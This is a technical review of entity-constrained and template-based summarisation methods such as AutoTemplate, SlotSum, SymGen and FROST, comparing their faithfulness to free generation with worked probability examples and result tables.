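Premise 1 would be false if a free generator already copied names and numbers correctly but often misstated what happened. Fixing the entities would then prevent few errors. The other three premises would still guarantee a faithful summary, but its faithfulness would be due to the connecting text. Entity errors have probably become a smaller share of mistakes in news summaries since 2020, so premise 1 is weaker than it was.

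If premise 2 is false, the generator can receive "$3 million" and write "$3 billion". Instructions alone do not prevent such changes. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) gave GPT-4o an employment contract template with prescribed wording and asked it to produce finished documents. Only one of the five contracts followed the template, although none contained an invented fact.

If premise 3 is false, the system consistently prints the wrong entities. For example, if the extractor picks 2021 from elsewhere in the article, the summary has to include that date. Entities can also be correct but badly chosen. A list of Acme, its street address and its founder's age might be accurate but leave out the purchase.

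Premise 4 fails for "Acme sued Birch in 2019 for $3 million", which keeps all four entities but can still misstate what happened. Iso (2022) concedes in *AutoTemplate* that inserting entities by code may lower the risk of unfaithful entities, because the model does not write them, but that the rest of the text can still be unfaithful.

### Two factorisations

Free generation goes straight from the source x to the summary y:

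`p(y | x)`

Selection followed by infilling first picks the content C, meaning the entities and any relation labels that the system extracts with them:

`p(C | x) × p(y | C)`

By the chain rule of probability, the second factor is p(y | C, x). Leaving out x assumes that the wording doesn't depend on the source once C is known. This is reasonable if C correctly records both the entities and the relations between them, but not if C only lists Acme, Birch, 2019 and $3 million, because "bought" and "sued" both fit that list.

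An infilling model without access to the source cannot copy wrong details from it. Suppose the article also reports that Cedar bought Dune for $5 million. A model with access to the article might attach Dune's price to Birch, but a model given only the four Acme entities does not have that price in its input. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) studies hallucination detection using financial texts that invite this mistake, with similar company names and interleaved figures.

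An infilling model that does not see the source cannot check how the entities are related. If the extractor mislabels a purchase as a lawsuit, nothing in the model's input contradicts the label. If there is no label, the model fills in whatever usually links two company names and a sum of money. *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) uses this tendency to train a program that corrects errors. It masks phrases in correct summaries, has an infilling model propose replacements, and uses the lower-ranked candidates as training examples, on the hypothesis that they will often be plausible but false. This infilling model does receive relevant context from the source, and its top-ranked candidates are hypothesised to be correct more often than not.

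Some systems keep the source document available while the model writes the summary. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) train one model to write an entity plan c and then a summary s of the document d, so the probability of the two together is p(c | d) × p(s | c, d). The model can use the document to work out how the planned entities are related, but it can also pick up anything else in it.

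*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) shows that highlighting passages does not confine a model to them. The system selects passages from several documents, groups them, and writes one sentence from each group, with the passages highlighted in their original context. Annotators found 109 sentences that the selected passages did not fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the details missing from the selected passages often came from the same sentence as a highlighted passage or from an adjacent one. These additions were mostly harmless, since the source did contain them.

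### A numerical example

The Acme sentence has four entities and three links: who bought whom, when, and for how much. Suppose a free generator gets each of these seven items right 95% of the time, and that errors are independent. The probability that the whole sentence is right is

`0.95^4 × 0.95^3 = 0.95^7 ≈ 0.70`

Now let an extractor choose the entities, with accuracy e for each one, and let the infilling model get each link right 95% of the time. The probability becomes

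`e^4 × 0.95^3`

With a 98% accurate extractor this is about 0.79, and with a 90% accurate extractor about 0.56. The links contribute the same factor to both systems, so they break even at e = 0.95, where the extractor chooses entities as accurately as the free generator writes them. A less accurate extractor makes the summary worse. Even a perfect extractor would only raise the figure to 0.86, because the links can still be wrong.

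The assumption that both systems are equally good at links is generous to an infilling model that cannot see the source. If its accuracy on each link is q, fixing the entities helps only when

`e^4 × q^3 > 0.95^7, or e > 0.95 × (0.95 / q)^(3/4)`

| Entity accuracy | Whole sentence right, links 95% accurate | Whole sentence right, links 90% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 56% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% | 59% |
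| 98% | 79% | 67% |
| 100% | 86% | 73% |

If the links are 90% accurate (q = 90%), the extractor must be about 98.9% accurate to match free generation. If q falls below about 88.7%, even a perfect extractor can't match it. A fairly small loss of accuracy in the connecting text can therefore cancel the whole benefit of fixing the entities.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A summariser that confuses Acme with Cedar will probably get the price wrong as well, and when errors cluster, the same number of errors leaves more sentences with none. Clustering would help both systems, but probably free generation more, since in free generation one model writes both the entities and the links.

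The tagger and relation classifier of Shah and colleagues score 0.79 and 0.69. If these scores are treated as rough accuracies per item, a sentence with four entities and three links would be entirely right about 13% of the time. A free generator would need only about 75% accuracy per item to match that. Their summaries usually rest on fewer facts, so 13% is too low an estimate for the actual system, but components this weak are still far from satisfying premise 3.

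Extraction can improve without a better model. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, run the same extraction prompt several times and have a language model judge the answers. They prove that if the runs are independent, the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of runs. Their experiments on controlled extraction tasks match the theory, although the judges were simulated.

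If a 90% accurate extractor runs three times and its errors are independent for a given input, at least two runs are right about 97% of the time. Taking a majority vote would then lift the Acme example from 56% to about 77%. But an extractor that misreads an ambiguous passage may misread it the same way every time, and repetition would then make the wrong answer look well supported.

The argument is stronger when the input is a trustworthy table or database, because the values need no extraction. In this task, called data-to-text generation, separating content from wording has worked well. In *Step-by-Step* (2019), a system with a separate planning stage was about as fluent as a strong end-to-end model and substantially more faithful to the input. *Neural data-to-text generation* (2019) also favours separate stages, and describes end-to-end models that wrote text unrelated to the data when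 given unfamiliar subjects.

*A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from several such comparisons. The same benefit may not extend to summarising articles, because the system must first build the table, and any errors in the table carry over into the summary.

### Three strengths of constraint

Systems that "fix" entities do not all enforce the same thing, and much of the confusion about premise 2 comes from treating them alike.

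| Constraint | What it rules out | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The entity is guaranteed to appear | Omission or alteration of a chosen entity | Extra entities, false links |
| The entity is encouraged | Nothing with certainty | Omissions, alterations, extra entities, false links |
| No other entity is allowed | Names, dates and numbers outside the list | Omissions, false links, invented claims without an entity |

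AutoTemplate is designed to guarantee that a summary contains every entity it is given. The model receives a list of entities, each paired with a marker, and writes a text containing the markers. Ordinary code then replaces each marker with its entity, so the model cannot misspell a name. The model could still leave out a marker, but in Iso's tests on news articles every summary contained all its entities. CTRLsum, which receives a similar list but writes the names itself, included all of them in 75% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries.

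However, AutoTemplate is designed for the model to use every entity on the list, including any mistaken ones. A generator with access to the source might notice that an extracted date is wrong and leave it out.

The entity plan guides the summary but does not strictly bind it, as Narayan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In one experiment, they deleted from each plan the entities that were missing from the document and generated the summary again. On articles whose reference summaries use only entities from the source, entity precision rose from 0.751 to 0.943. The improvement is large, but a strict ban on entities outside the plan would have brought the score close to 1, apart from errors in recognising and matching names.

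Guaranteeing or encouraging the use of fixed entities does not prevent a summary from adding other details. One of Iso's examples concerns the boxer Amir Khan, with a list of 18 entities and no dates. AutoTemplate's summary includes all 18, but also describes Khan as preparing to face Floyd Mayweather in Las Vegas "on May 2". Later, it gives Manny Pacquiao as Mayweather's next opponent. Mayweather fought Pacquiao in Las Vegas on 2 May 2015, so the connecting text added a date and attached it to the wrong boxer.

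A closed list would have excluded the date, but not the claim that Khan was preparing to fight Mayweather. Such a list is also hard to enforce, because a program must first decide which words count as entities. When describing the Spanish footballer Marc Muniesa, Zhu and colleagues' system, SlotSum, corrected his name and date of birth from an outside database but still called him "portuguese", because the nationality was in the template, not in a slot. A name recogniser that ignores adjectives of nationality would miss the error. A stricter check would also block harmless inferences, such as "France" for a wedding in Provence.

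The argument needs a guarantee that the summary will contain all the chosen entities and no others. Even that guarantee would only satisfy premise 2 and rule out one way premise 4 could fail.

### The argument from inspection

A system with separate slots may be useful even if its first output is no more accurate, because a checker can see where the facts are. In ordinary prose, the checker has to read every word and decide which ones make claims. Zhu and colleagues argue that slots make errors easy to locate and replace, as with Muniesa's date of birth. *FACTS* (2025) extends the idea to tables. A language model writes a database query and a template, and code inserts the results, so a checker can examine the query as well as the finished sentence.

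*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is the best test of the idea. Its method, SymGen, has a language model write references to table fields instead of values. Code then fills in the values, and a reader can point at a number to see which field it came from.

In 20 basketball summaries from each of two models, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. Searching the finished text for values from the table found the right field less than half the time, because the same number often appears in several fields. Recording a fact's origin during generation therefore has an advantage over reconstructing it afterwards.

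Sixty people then checked basketball summaries with and without these links. The researchers planted errors by replacing a reference with another whose value differed by no more than two. With the links, people took 20% less time on average and felt 5% more confident, but were no more likely to find the errors. The result is disappointing because all the planted errors were in slots, where the links should be most useful.

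Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also did not study errors in the surrounding text, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A checker who concentrates on the highlighted numbers could plausibly miss a wrong verb between them.

Slobodkin and colleagues found a larger saving in time. Annotators needed 22 seconds to check a summary's text against its selected passages, compared with 47 seconds for a system that cites whole documents. They judged that the selected passages fully supported 79.9% of sentences, and that whole documents fully supported 89.3%. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a whole document supports more than a short extract. On long answers to questions, the shorter citations were quicker to check and more often sufficient (94.4% against 87.6%).

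People can also inspect templates before the system produces anything, as long as there are few enough to read. On one standard data-to-text test, *TempLM* (2022) reports a template system that never stated an incorrect value. But a comparison system accumulated 39,964 templates when it used a full training set. Nobody is likely to check that many by hand, so separating slots from wording then helps little in practice.

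### The case for free generation

A free generator can use the whole source as it generates each word. It can produce "bought" and "Birch" together, and if the sentence turns out to need the seller's name or a qualification such as "reportedly", it can still draw on the article. A system that selects its entities first has to predict what the sentence will need, and an infilling model without the source cannot compensate for a wrong prediction.

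Free generation can also benefit from reliable facts without fixing them in the text. Zhu and colleagues compared SlotSum with BART on short biographies of artists and footballers, and having the facts apparently mattered more than fixing them. When SlotSum filled its slots with its own unverified predictions, it scored 0.207 on FactCC, against 0.416 for BART generating freely. When both systems were given a list of true facts as input, BART scored 0.842, and the best version of SlotSum, which also filled its slots from those facts, scored 0.787.

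FactCC scores reworded text unreliably, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. In a human check of 20 biographies, SlotSum's unverified version and BART scored almost the same, at 1.460 and 1.458 out of 3. There is still no sign that slots help when their facts come from the same noisy source.

Another option is to generate drafts freely and then select one. In the Acme example, two independent drafts that are each right 70% of the time give a 91% chance that at least one is right, compared with 79% from a 98% accurate extractor. The selector works on complete sentences, so it can reject a false link as well as a false name.

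*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) takes this approach, assembling a summary from sentences in several drafts. In its published example, a news article summarised by Llama 3.1 8B, the score on the faithfulness metric AlignScore rose from 77.2 to 86.4, while the MiniCheck score rose only from 95.2 to 95.8. This is only one example. The 91% figure depends on a checker that always recognises the correct draft, and existing detectors fall well short of that, so a real system would gain less.

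## Templates with placeholders and how they are filled

In placeholder systems, the model writes text containing markers, and code replaces the markers with entities. These systems differ in whether the entities or the template come first. AutoTemplate, by Iso, starts from a list of entities and writes a template around them. SlotSum, by Zhu and colleagues, writes the template first and then looks for values to put in it. Some systems from 2025 and 2026 insert whole source sentences in a similar way, or fix entire claims before the model writes anything.

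### Entities first

To make a training example for AutoTemplate, a program takes an article and its reference summary, finds the entities in the summary and labels them in order of appearance. It replaces each entity in the summary with its placeholder and puts the list of entities in front of the article. One of the paper's examples is a news story about the Japanese emperor. With numbers in place of the paper's letters, the pair looks roughly like this:

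`input: (1) Japan (2) Akihito | Crown Prince Naruhito could then ...`

`output: (1) is considering legal changes to let Emperor (2) abdicate at the end of 2018`

A standard sequence-to-sequence model, in this case T5, learns to produce the output from the input, so it models

`p(template | entities, article)`

For a new article, the model writes the template with ordinary beam search. The article stays in the input, so the model can use it to work out how Japan and Akihito are related. But the model can also write facts that are not on the list. In this example, the title "Emperor" and the year 2018 are connecting text, and the code does not check either.

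When Iso replaced the numbered markers with identical ones, ROUGE-1 fell from 51.0 to 48.1 on CNN/DailyMail and from 50.5 to 45.7 on XSum. With identical markers, only the order of the list links a gap to a particular entity.

The main comparison is with BART and CTRLsum. CTRLsum receives the same list of entities as AutoTemplate but generates the entities itself. A summary passes the inclusion test only if it contains every entity on its list. The last two columns show how many sentences were accepted by a classifier trained on grammatical acceptability judgments.

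| System | Receives the list | All entities included, CNN/DailyMail | All entities included, XSum | Acceptable sentences, CNN/DailyMail | Acceptable sentences, XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART | No | 26.12% | 46.69% | 96.77% | 98.88% |
| CTRLsum | Yes | 75.46% | 86.32% | 96.68% | 99.01% |
| AutoTemplate | Yes | 100% | 100% | 96.38% | 98.91% |
| Reference summaries | – | – | – | 91.55% | 98.73% |

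BART's inclusion rates show how often a free generator happens to include every entity that the writer of the reference summary chose. They do not measure how well BART follows the entity list, because BART never receives it.

The entity lists average 4.53 entities on CNN/DailyMail and 2.11 on XSum. If every list had the average length and omissions were independent, CTRLsum would be including each entity about 94% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 93% on XSum. At 94% per entity, only about 54% of summaries would include every entity from a list of ten. CTRLsum's success rate does fall as the lists get longer, while AutoTemplate's stays at 100%.

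AutoTemplate's fluency score is within 0.4 percentage points of BART's on both datasets, but this test is weak. The human-written summaries of CNN/DailyMail scored about five points below all three systems, perhaps because news highlights often have a clipped style. The classifier also scores one sentence at a time, so it cannot detect when a summary's sentences fit together badly.

### Other ways to force words into a text

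Iso also compared AutoTemplate with older methods on a simpler task, in which a system has no source document and must write a sentence containing one to six given keywords.

Constrained beam search leaves the model unchanged but alters the search to favour partial sentences that contain more of the keywords. Because the model is not conditioned on the keywords, it may start a sentence that has no natural place for them. Iso reports that the method often omits some keywords, although the results table gives its success rate only as "at most 100%".

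Insertion models start with the keywords and add words between them, much as the blank language model does, so the keywords always remain in the output. One of them, CGMH, proposes random edits and accepts or rejects each according to its probability. Another, CBART, inserts and revises words at several positions in parallel. Because such models do not generate text from left to right, they have generally needed more complicated training to produce good prose.

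The table gives BLEU-4, a score for how many short word sequences a sentence shares with the original one.

| System | Method | All keywords included | BLEU-4, news sentences | BLEU-4, Yelp reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GBS | Constrained beam search | At most 100% | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| CGMH | Insertion | 100% | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| POINTER | Insertion | 100% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| CBART | Insertion | 100% | 6.6 | 9.0 |
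| InstructGPT | Instruction in the prompt | 92% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| AutoTemplate, smallest | Placeholders | 100% | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| AutoTemplate, largest | Placeholders | 100% | 8.1 | 11.1 |

The paper's claim that AutoTemplate beats every baseline by a large margin holds for the larger versions on BLEU, but the smallest version scored below CBART on news sentences. CBART has nearly seven times as many parameters, so this is still a good result for placeholders. InstructGPT was an early instruction-following model, and a current model would probably score differently from its 92%.

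For one set of keywords, "leading", "currency", "software" and "industry", the original sentence was about a supplier of supply chain software for banks. AutoTemplate wrote about a company that supplies currency management software to the financial services industry, while CBART produced a fragment about a trading software industry. All three texts contain the four keywords, but each is about something different. In summarisation, the article should rule out the wrong versions, but the placeholders do not ensure this.

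### Where the entity list comes from

In the summarisation tests, AutoTemplate was given a list of entities from the reference summary, in the order they appear there. The list therefore specified which people, places and dates to write about and, to some extent, how to arrange them. In real use there is no reference summary, so another program or a person would have to make these choices.

The entity list accounts for much of the improvement in ROUGE. On XSum, most of the gain came from the list. BART without a list reached a ROUGE-1 of 44.2, CTRLsum with the same list as AutoTemplate but no placeholders reached 50.1, and the medium-sized version of AutoTemplate reached 50.5. On CNN/DailyMail, placeholders seem to have added more, since CTRLsum reached 47.6 and the same version of AutoTemplate reached 51.0.

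The list can also include entities that the article does not mention, since more than half of the location entities in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the source. A system that includes every listed entity has to put many unsupported names into its summaries, and a strictly faithful system would have failed the inclusion test on those articles. The 100% measures control over the output. Iso did not measure faithfulness and does not claim to guarantee it, and the boxing summary contained a false statement even though it included every entity.

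A reader who supplies the list can get a summary about a particular person or company, provided the article has something to report about them. For an article about a phone case modelled on Nintendo's Game Boy, Iso gave the system two different lists. When the list included the developer Chris Gallizzi, the summary quoted him on the purpose of the device. When it included the manufacturer Hyperkin instead, the summary explained that the product had begun as an April Fool's joke.

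### Template first

SlotSum writes the opening of a person's biography, about 26 words long, from web pages about them. Zhu and colleagues built a dataset covering 27,372 artists and footballers by matching biography openings from Wikipedia with tables of facts about the same people.

To make the training templates, a program looks in each human-written summary for the values in the person's fact table and replaces them with field names such as "birth date" or "current club". The wording may differ from the table, so the program accepts approximate matches:

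`similarity(a, b) = 1 − edits(a, b) / (length of a + length of b)`

Here "edits" is the number of characters that must be inserted or deleted to turn one string into the other. The program first sorts the words in each string, so "March 27" and "27 March" count as identical. It makes a slot if the similarity is at least 0.8.

Anything below the threshold stays in the template as ordinary text. If the table has "Stoke City" and the summary has only "Stoke", five characters differ out of a combined length of 15, so the score is 0.67 and the name does not become a slot. The model would then learn to write the club's name itself. Facts that are missing from the table also stay in the text. Only about 10% of the examples have a slot for nationality, compared with 79% for date of birth, although biographies of this kind usually open with both. That is probably why SlotSum wrote the wrong nationality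 for the footballer Marc Muniesa outside any slot.

At run time, a BART model reads the web pages and writes a template. A separate model then receives the person's name, one field name and the web pages, and predicts the value. If an outside source has a value for a field with a similar name, the program can use that instead. Zhu and colleagues tested three policies:

| Policy | Outside value available | No outside value |
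| --- | --- | --- |
| All-Predict | Use the prediction anyway | Use the prediction |
| Predict | Use the outside value | Use the prediction |
| Discard | Use the outside value | Leave the slot empty |

Only All-Predict works from the same evidence as an ordinary summariser, and it did not improve on BART in FactCC scores or in the human check of 20 biographies. In that check, annotators tried to answer three questions about each person using only the generated summary. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and a question the summary did not answer scored 0.1.

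With outside facts, the human score rose from about 1.46, the score of both All-Predict and BART, to 2.048 for Discard and 2.075 for Predict. This is a substantial gain of about 12 more correct answers out of 60 questions. However, the fact tables and the human-written summaries behind the questions both describe the same people in Wikipedia's terms, so the outside source was unusually likely to contain the answers. Outside facts also make a summary more factual without making it more faithful, because the table may supply a birth date that none of the web pages mention.

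### The same facts for both systems

BART had no access to the fact tables in that comparison. A further experiment removes much of this disadvantage by giving every model the field names from the person's fact table, and then the values as well. The results table gives the FactCC scores.

| Added to the input | BART | T5 | PEGASUS | SlotSum, All-Predict | SlotSum, Predict | SlotSum, Discard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
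| Nothing | 0.416 | 0.218 | 0.454 | 0.207 | 0.559 | 0.585 |
| Field names | 0.304 | 0.211 | 0.376 | 0.213 | 0.577 | 0.592 |
| Field names and values | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.773 | 0.787 |

The last row is the fairest test of placeholders, and there BART and T5 both beat every version of SlotSum. On UniEval, another automatic measure, BART and Discard were almost level (0.360 and 0.354), and T5 was lower (0.321). PEGASUS did worse than Discard on both measures. Most of SlotSum's earlier lead therefore probably came from having the facts. Zhu and colleagues note that the task has become data-to-text generation by this stage, and attribute SlotSum's slightly lower scores to a loss of fluency when code inserts values into a sentence.

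All-Predict stayed at 0.243 even when the input included the true values. This is probably because the list went only to the model that writes the template, not to the one that fills the slots, but the paper does not discuss this.

The middle row helps explain why predicted values do badly. Giving BART field names without values made its summaries more similar to the references, raising ROUGE-1 from 46.0 to 48.1, but lowered its FactCC score by more than a quarter. PEGASUS followed the same pattern, while T5's FactCC score barely changed. A field name prompts the model to mention a fact whether or not the web pages contain it. Xiong and colleagues' rigid scaffold had a similar effect. Some of the drop may also occur simply because a summary with more facts has more chances to conflict with the source.

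These results come from BART and other models from the same period. Zhu and colleagues left out larger models because ChatGPT could produce near copies of the Wikipedia openings without any web pages as input.

### Copying values and pointing to them

A large language model can also fill a template itself, with no code to protect the values or the wording. In the employment contract test by Lauritsen and Westermann, GPT-4o mostly put names and job titles in the right slots, but changed text that was supposed to stay fixed. The template had five slots, one of which controlled whether a section on seminar days appeared. GPT-4o had to ask the user for missing information and then write the contract. It sometimes asked about details the template already specified, such as the number of seminar days or the start date, and replaced the fixed text with the answers. It also handled the optional section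 wrongly in one contract.

The sample was only five contracts. The model also dates from November 2024, so a current one might follow the template better. But code could avoid the problem with any model by inserting the user's answers into the slots and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Lauritsen and Westermann recommend such methods where the wording has to remain intact.

Newer evidence suggests that models copy values well when they receive only a few. Cheng, Han and Sun (2026), in *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, describe a system at the company Eight Sleep that turns sleep-tracker data into short messages. Code compares the night's figures with the user's average, chooses which measurement to report, and decides which explanations the user's logs support. It then passes a short brief of the results to a language model, which writes the message, including the numbers.

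The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 280 nights of data from 20 users. They then let a language model take over one step at a time. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Work done by a language model | Wrong or unsupported numbers | Wrong measurement chosen | Messages with an unsupported explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final message only | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
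| Final message and comparison with the average | 16.9% | 41% | 7% |
| Final message and choice of measurement | 1.2% | 65.8% | 9% |
| Final message and choice of explanations | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Final message and the brief | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Everything, with worked examples in the prompt | 24% | 68.6% | 2% |

One of the printed errors is a message saying that the user slept 1 hour 38 minutes less than average, when the true difference was 1 hour 9 minutes. Mistakes like this became rare once code did the arithmetic, even though nothing forced the model to copy the result. The error rate was then 0.7%, so placeholders could not have made the numbers much more accurate. The "wrong measurement" column calls for more caution, because it counts disagreement with the company's selection rule, and a different choice may have been just as useful to the reader.

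In SymGen, by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, a language model chooses which fields the placeholders refer to as it writes. The model either writes the references directly or writes ordinary prose first and then converts it. If it refers to a field that does not exist, the program prints "undefined" in its place, which a reader can spot far more easily than a plausible invented number. This happened in up to 4% of outputs, depending on the model and the task.

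A reference can also contain a calculation, such as adding the points from two quarters of a basketball game. On a set of school mathematics problems with very large numbers, GPT-4 solved 75% when it used code for the arithmetic in this way and 64% when it reasoned in prose.

The researchers also tested whether references prevent a model from falling back on what it has memorised. They collected details of 167 famous scientists, made altered versions of those details, and had GPT-3.5 write obituaries. References gave no clear overall gain. A question-answering model recovered the specified facts from 71.8% of the answers with references and 69.1% of those without, but when the prompt included two examples, the figures were 78.6% and 79.3%. Code copies an altered birthplace correctly wherever the model refers to it, but the model can still leave that field out, and texts with references left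 slightly more questions unanswered.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) moves the check to the software that displays the text. Each number is linked to a structured claim, and a verifier compares the two under a declared rule, such as exact equality or rounding. Numbers that pass are marked "verified" and all others are treated as unverified by default, so the model cannot mark its own numbers as verified. Solatorio proves several properties of this protocol, including that it fails safely. However, the mark applies only to the number, and a check of the figure alone would pass both "prices rose by 3%" and "prices fell by 3%".

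### Inserting whole sentences

If a slot holds a complete sentence from the source, the relations inside that sentence come from the source too. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used this approach to answer doctors' questions from hospital notes. A language model picks the relevant sentences and drafts a template for the answer, and code then inserts the sentences word for word.

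The paper's own example shows how a template can still introduce errors. The template introduces the reasons for an emergency operation, then lists three sentences from the notes. One reports that the patient arrived with a ruptured aneurysm, which is the reason. Another describes the operation. The last reports that the wound is healing well, which cannot be a reason for the surgery that caused the wound. The answer is therefore partly false, even though every inserted sentence is a quotation. Kovács and colleagues warn that templates may introduce such subtle errors and recommend checking them.

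The competition also limited answers to 75 words. The inserted sentences often exceeded that, so a language model rewrote the answer to shorten it, and the quotations were no longer guaranteed to be exact. In the surgery example, the rewriting happened to help because it dropped the misleading opening and reduced the sentence about the wound to a cross-reference.

Choosing which sentences to cite was at least as hard as framing them. Of the sentences the system cited, 48.1% had been marked essential by human annotators, and the system cited 56.8% of all the essential sentences. The organisers' baseline, a larger Llama model, was more selective. Of the sentences it cited, 71.6% were essential, but it cited 21.9% of all the essential ones.

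A system can avoid misleading frames by using no model-written text. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) answer questions about computational linguistics using only passages quoted from research papers, and call the result "hallucination-free". The description is fair in that the system cannot invent a sentence, but it can quote the wrong passage or omit a necessary one.

The researchers tested the selection step on 100 pairs, each made up of a query and a section of a paper. Their best model, which has only 150 million parameters, reached a word-level F1 of 53.6%. About 65% of the words it selected were in passages annotators had marked, and it found 45% of the marked words. The best large language model, GLM-5, had an F1 of 48.7%. One version of Mistral Small found 73% of the marked words, but only 34% of the words it selected were marked.

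Those scores partly reflect how subjective the task is. The annotators, who also wrote the paper, reduced one section of about 4,700 characters to one 92-character sentence, and another annotator might reasonably have kept more. There were only 20 queries, and the researchers did not measure agreement between annotators thoroughly. Still, choosing what to quote is clearly far from solved. In summarisation, a text made only of quotations is an extractive summary.

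### Fixing the claim as well as its values

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of slot filling with free writing. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote reports from statistical results, and every method received the same record of those results. In the "hybrid template", the language model picks values from the record for predefined slots, and code turns the filled slots into sentences.

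Their own method, claim-locked reporting, leaves less to the model. A program first builds a list of claims, each with a pointer to the evidence, the numbers, the direction of the effect and the strongest wording the evidence allows. Code prints the numbers and directions from this list, and the model writes only short passages to connect them.

One entry concerns brain scans of people with and without obesity. The initial analysis found 10,041 connections that differed between the groups, but only 8 remained after adjustment for body mass index. A template could have the correct figure, 10,041, in its slot and still misleadingly present it as an independent effect of obesity. The locked claim keeps both figures together and forbids the phrase "independent effect of obesity".

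The main accuracy test used reports on 30 clinical trial results. Each method produced 120 reports, and a reviewer who did not know which method had produced each one checked whether it gave the direction of the effect correctly. The table shows four of the seven methods.

| Method | Correct direction | Reversed direction | Unclear | Reversed, as a share of clear reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
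| Free-form | 103 | 14 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Free-form with citations to the evidence | 102 | 6 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Hybrid template | 102 | 17 | 1 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | 116 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The hybrid template reversed the direction of slightly more results than free writing, but the difference was only three reports and could easily be chance. Its slots do seem to have reduced fabrication. In a separate check of 800 reports per method, about 2.5% of the hybrid template's outputs contained a fabricated statistical result, compared with 5.9% for free writing and none for claim-locked reporting.

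FActScore, an automatic metric that checks a text's statements one by one against the evidence, would have missed some of these reversals. It gave a perfect score to a free-form report that had turned a decrease into an increase, because all the report's numbers came from the source. It also ranked claim-locked reporting last of the seven methods, at 0.55, partly because some correct reports showed the direction of a change only through the figures. One such report, which gave a change from 2.77 to 5.76, scored zero.

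The hybrid template's choice of content was also unstable. Fan and colleagues ran each method several times on the same data and measured how many of the numbers in the reports stayed the same. For the brain scans, the overlap was 32% for free writing, 61% for the hybrid template and 98.5% for claim-locked reporting. This stability shows how much of the content the model was still choosing, but not whether the content was accurate, since a system can repeat the same mistake every time.

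Claim-locked reporting got a perfect score largely because code prints the direction from the record. The connecting passages could have contradicted that direction, but the reviewer found none that did. However, the directions in the record were labels that human annotators had already agreed on, and the researchers left out trials that found no significant difference. A summariser that starts from an article has to extract the direction itself, and the relation classifier in Nutribullets Hybrid was right only 69% of the time. Locked claims based on such labels would repeat the classifier's mistakes.

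## Entity plans that guide free generation

In a planning system, the model starts with an outline of what the summary will mention. A program or a person can correct the outline before the model turns it into sentences. The model still writes every word of the summary, including the names and numbers, without the code that protects the chosen facts in placeholder and claim-locked systems.

### How FROST plans a summary

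Narayan and colleagues built their planner, FROST, on PEGASUS, a pretrained summariser. To prepare the training data, a program finds the names, dates and numbers in each reference summary and puts them in front of it in order of appearance. For a two-sentence summary of the Disney film *Frozen*, the plan looks like this, with a triple bar between the sentences:

`Frozen | Disney ||| Princess Anna | Kristoff | Snow Queen Elsa`

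PEGASUS learns to generate the plan followed by the summary, with the usual training objective and no change to the network. Given a new article, the decoder generates a plan, then a summary in which each word depends on both the article and the plan. The plan can make "Kristoff" much more likely, but the decoder can still leave him out or add a character who is not in the plan.

FROST follows a plan closely if the plan resembles those it was trained on, which always listed exactly the entities in the summary. When Narayan and colleagues supplied the reference summary's entities as the plan, the entities in FROST's XSum summaries matched the reference's with an F1 of 98.6%. FROST can also generate its own plan, whereas CTRLsum needs another program to choose its keywords. A user can replace FROST's plan to change the summary's focus.

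FROST plans the whole summary before writing any of it. On CNN/DailyMail, this gave a ROUGE-1 of 45.7, compared with 44.7 for a version that alternated between planning a sentence and writing it. That comparison did not measure faithfulness. Some later systems for longer texts do plan one sentence at a time.

### Removing unsupported entities

Planning alone does not make a summary faithful, because FROST learns what to plan from the reference summaries. In XSum, 69% of the training summaries contain at least one entity that does not appear in the article, so the model learns to plan unsupported names.

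Narayan and colleagues tried two remedies. They filtered the training data, keeping only the 62,700 of XSum's 204,000 examples in which the article contains every entity in the summary. They also used a program to delete any entity, or part of one, that appeared in FROST's plan but not in the article. The decoder then wrote a new summary from the edited plan.

One article reports that the football club Walsall has signed a defender called Leahy from Falkirk. FROST planned "Walsall | Falkirk | Liam Leahy | two" and wrote that Liam Leahy had joined on a two-year deal. The program then deleted "Liam" and "two", and FROST wrote from the shortened plan that Walsall had signed Leahy "on a free transfer".

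According to the reference summary, his name is Luke and the contract runs for two years, so deletion removed one false detail and one true detail that was not in the article. The version trained on filtered data filled the gap with "for an undisclosed fee". A free transfer involves no fee, so at least one of these statements is wrong, but neither contains an entity that the program could have deleted.

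### What the human ratings support

Narayan and colleagues divided XSum's test articles into an easier set of 3,500, whose reference summaries use only entities from the article, and a harder set of 7,800, whose references contain outside entities. They drew 50 articles from each set and collected three ratings of every summary on a scale from 1 (fully unfaithful) to 5 (fully faithful). The entity precision scores in the table cover the full sets.

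| Training data | System | Entity precision, easier set | Human score, easier set | Entity precision, harder set | Human score, harder set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | PEGASUS | 0.800 | 4.20 | 0.361 | 3.15 |
| All | FROST | 0.751 | 4.13 | 0.357 | 3.31 |
| All | FROST with deletion | 0.943 | 4.09 | 0.746 | 3.53 |
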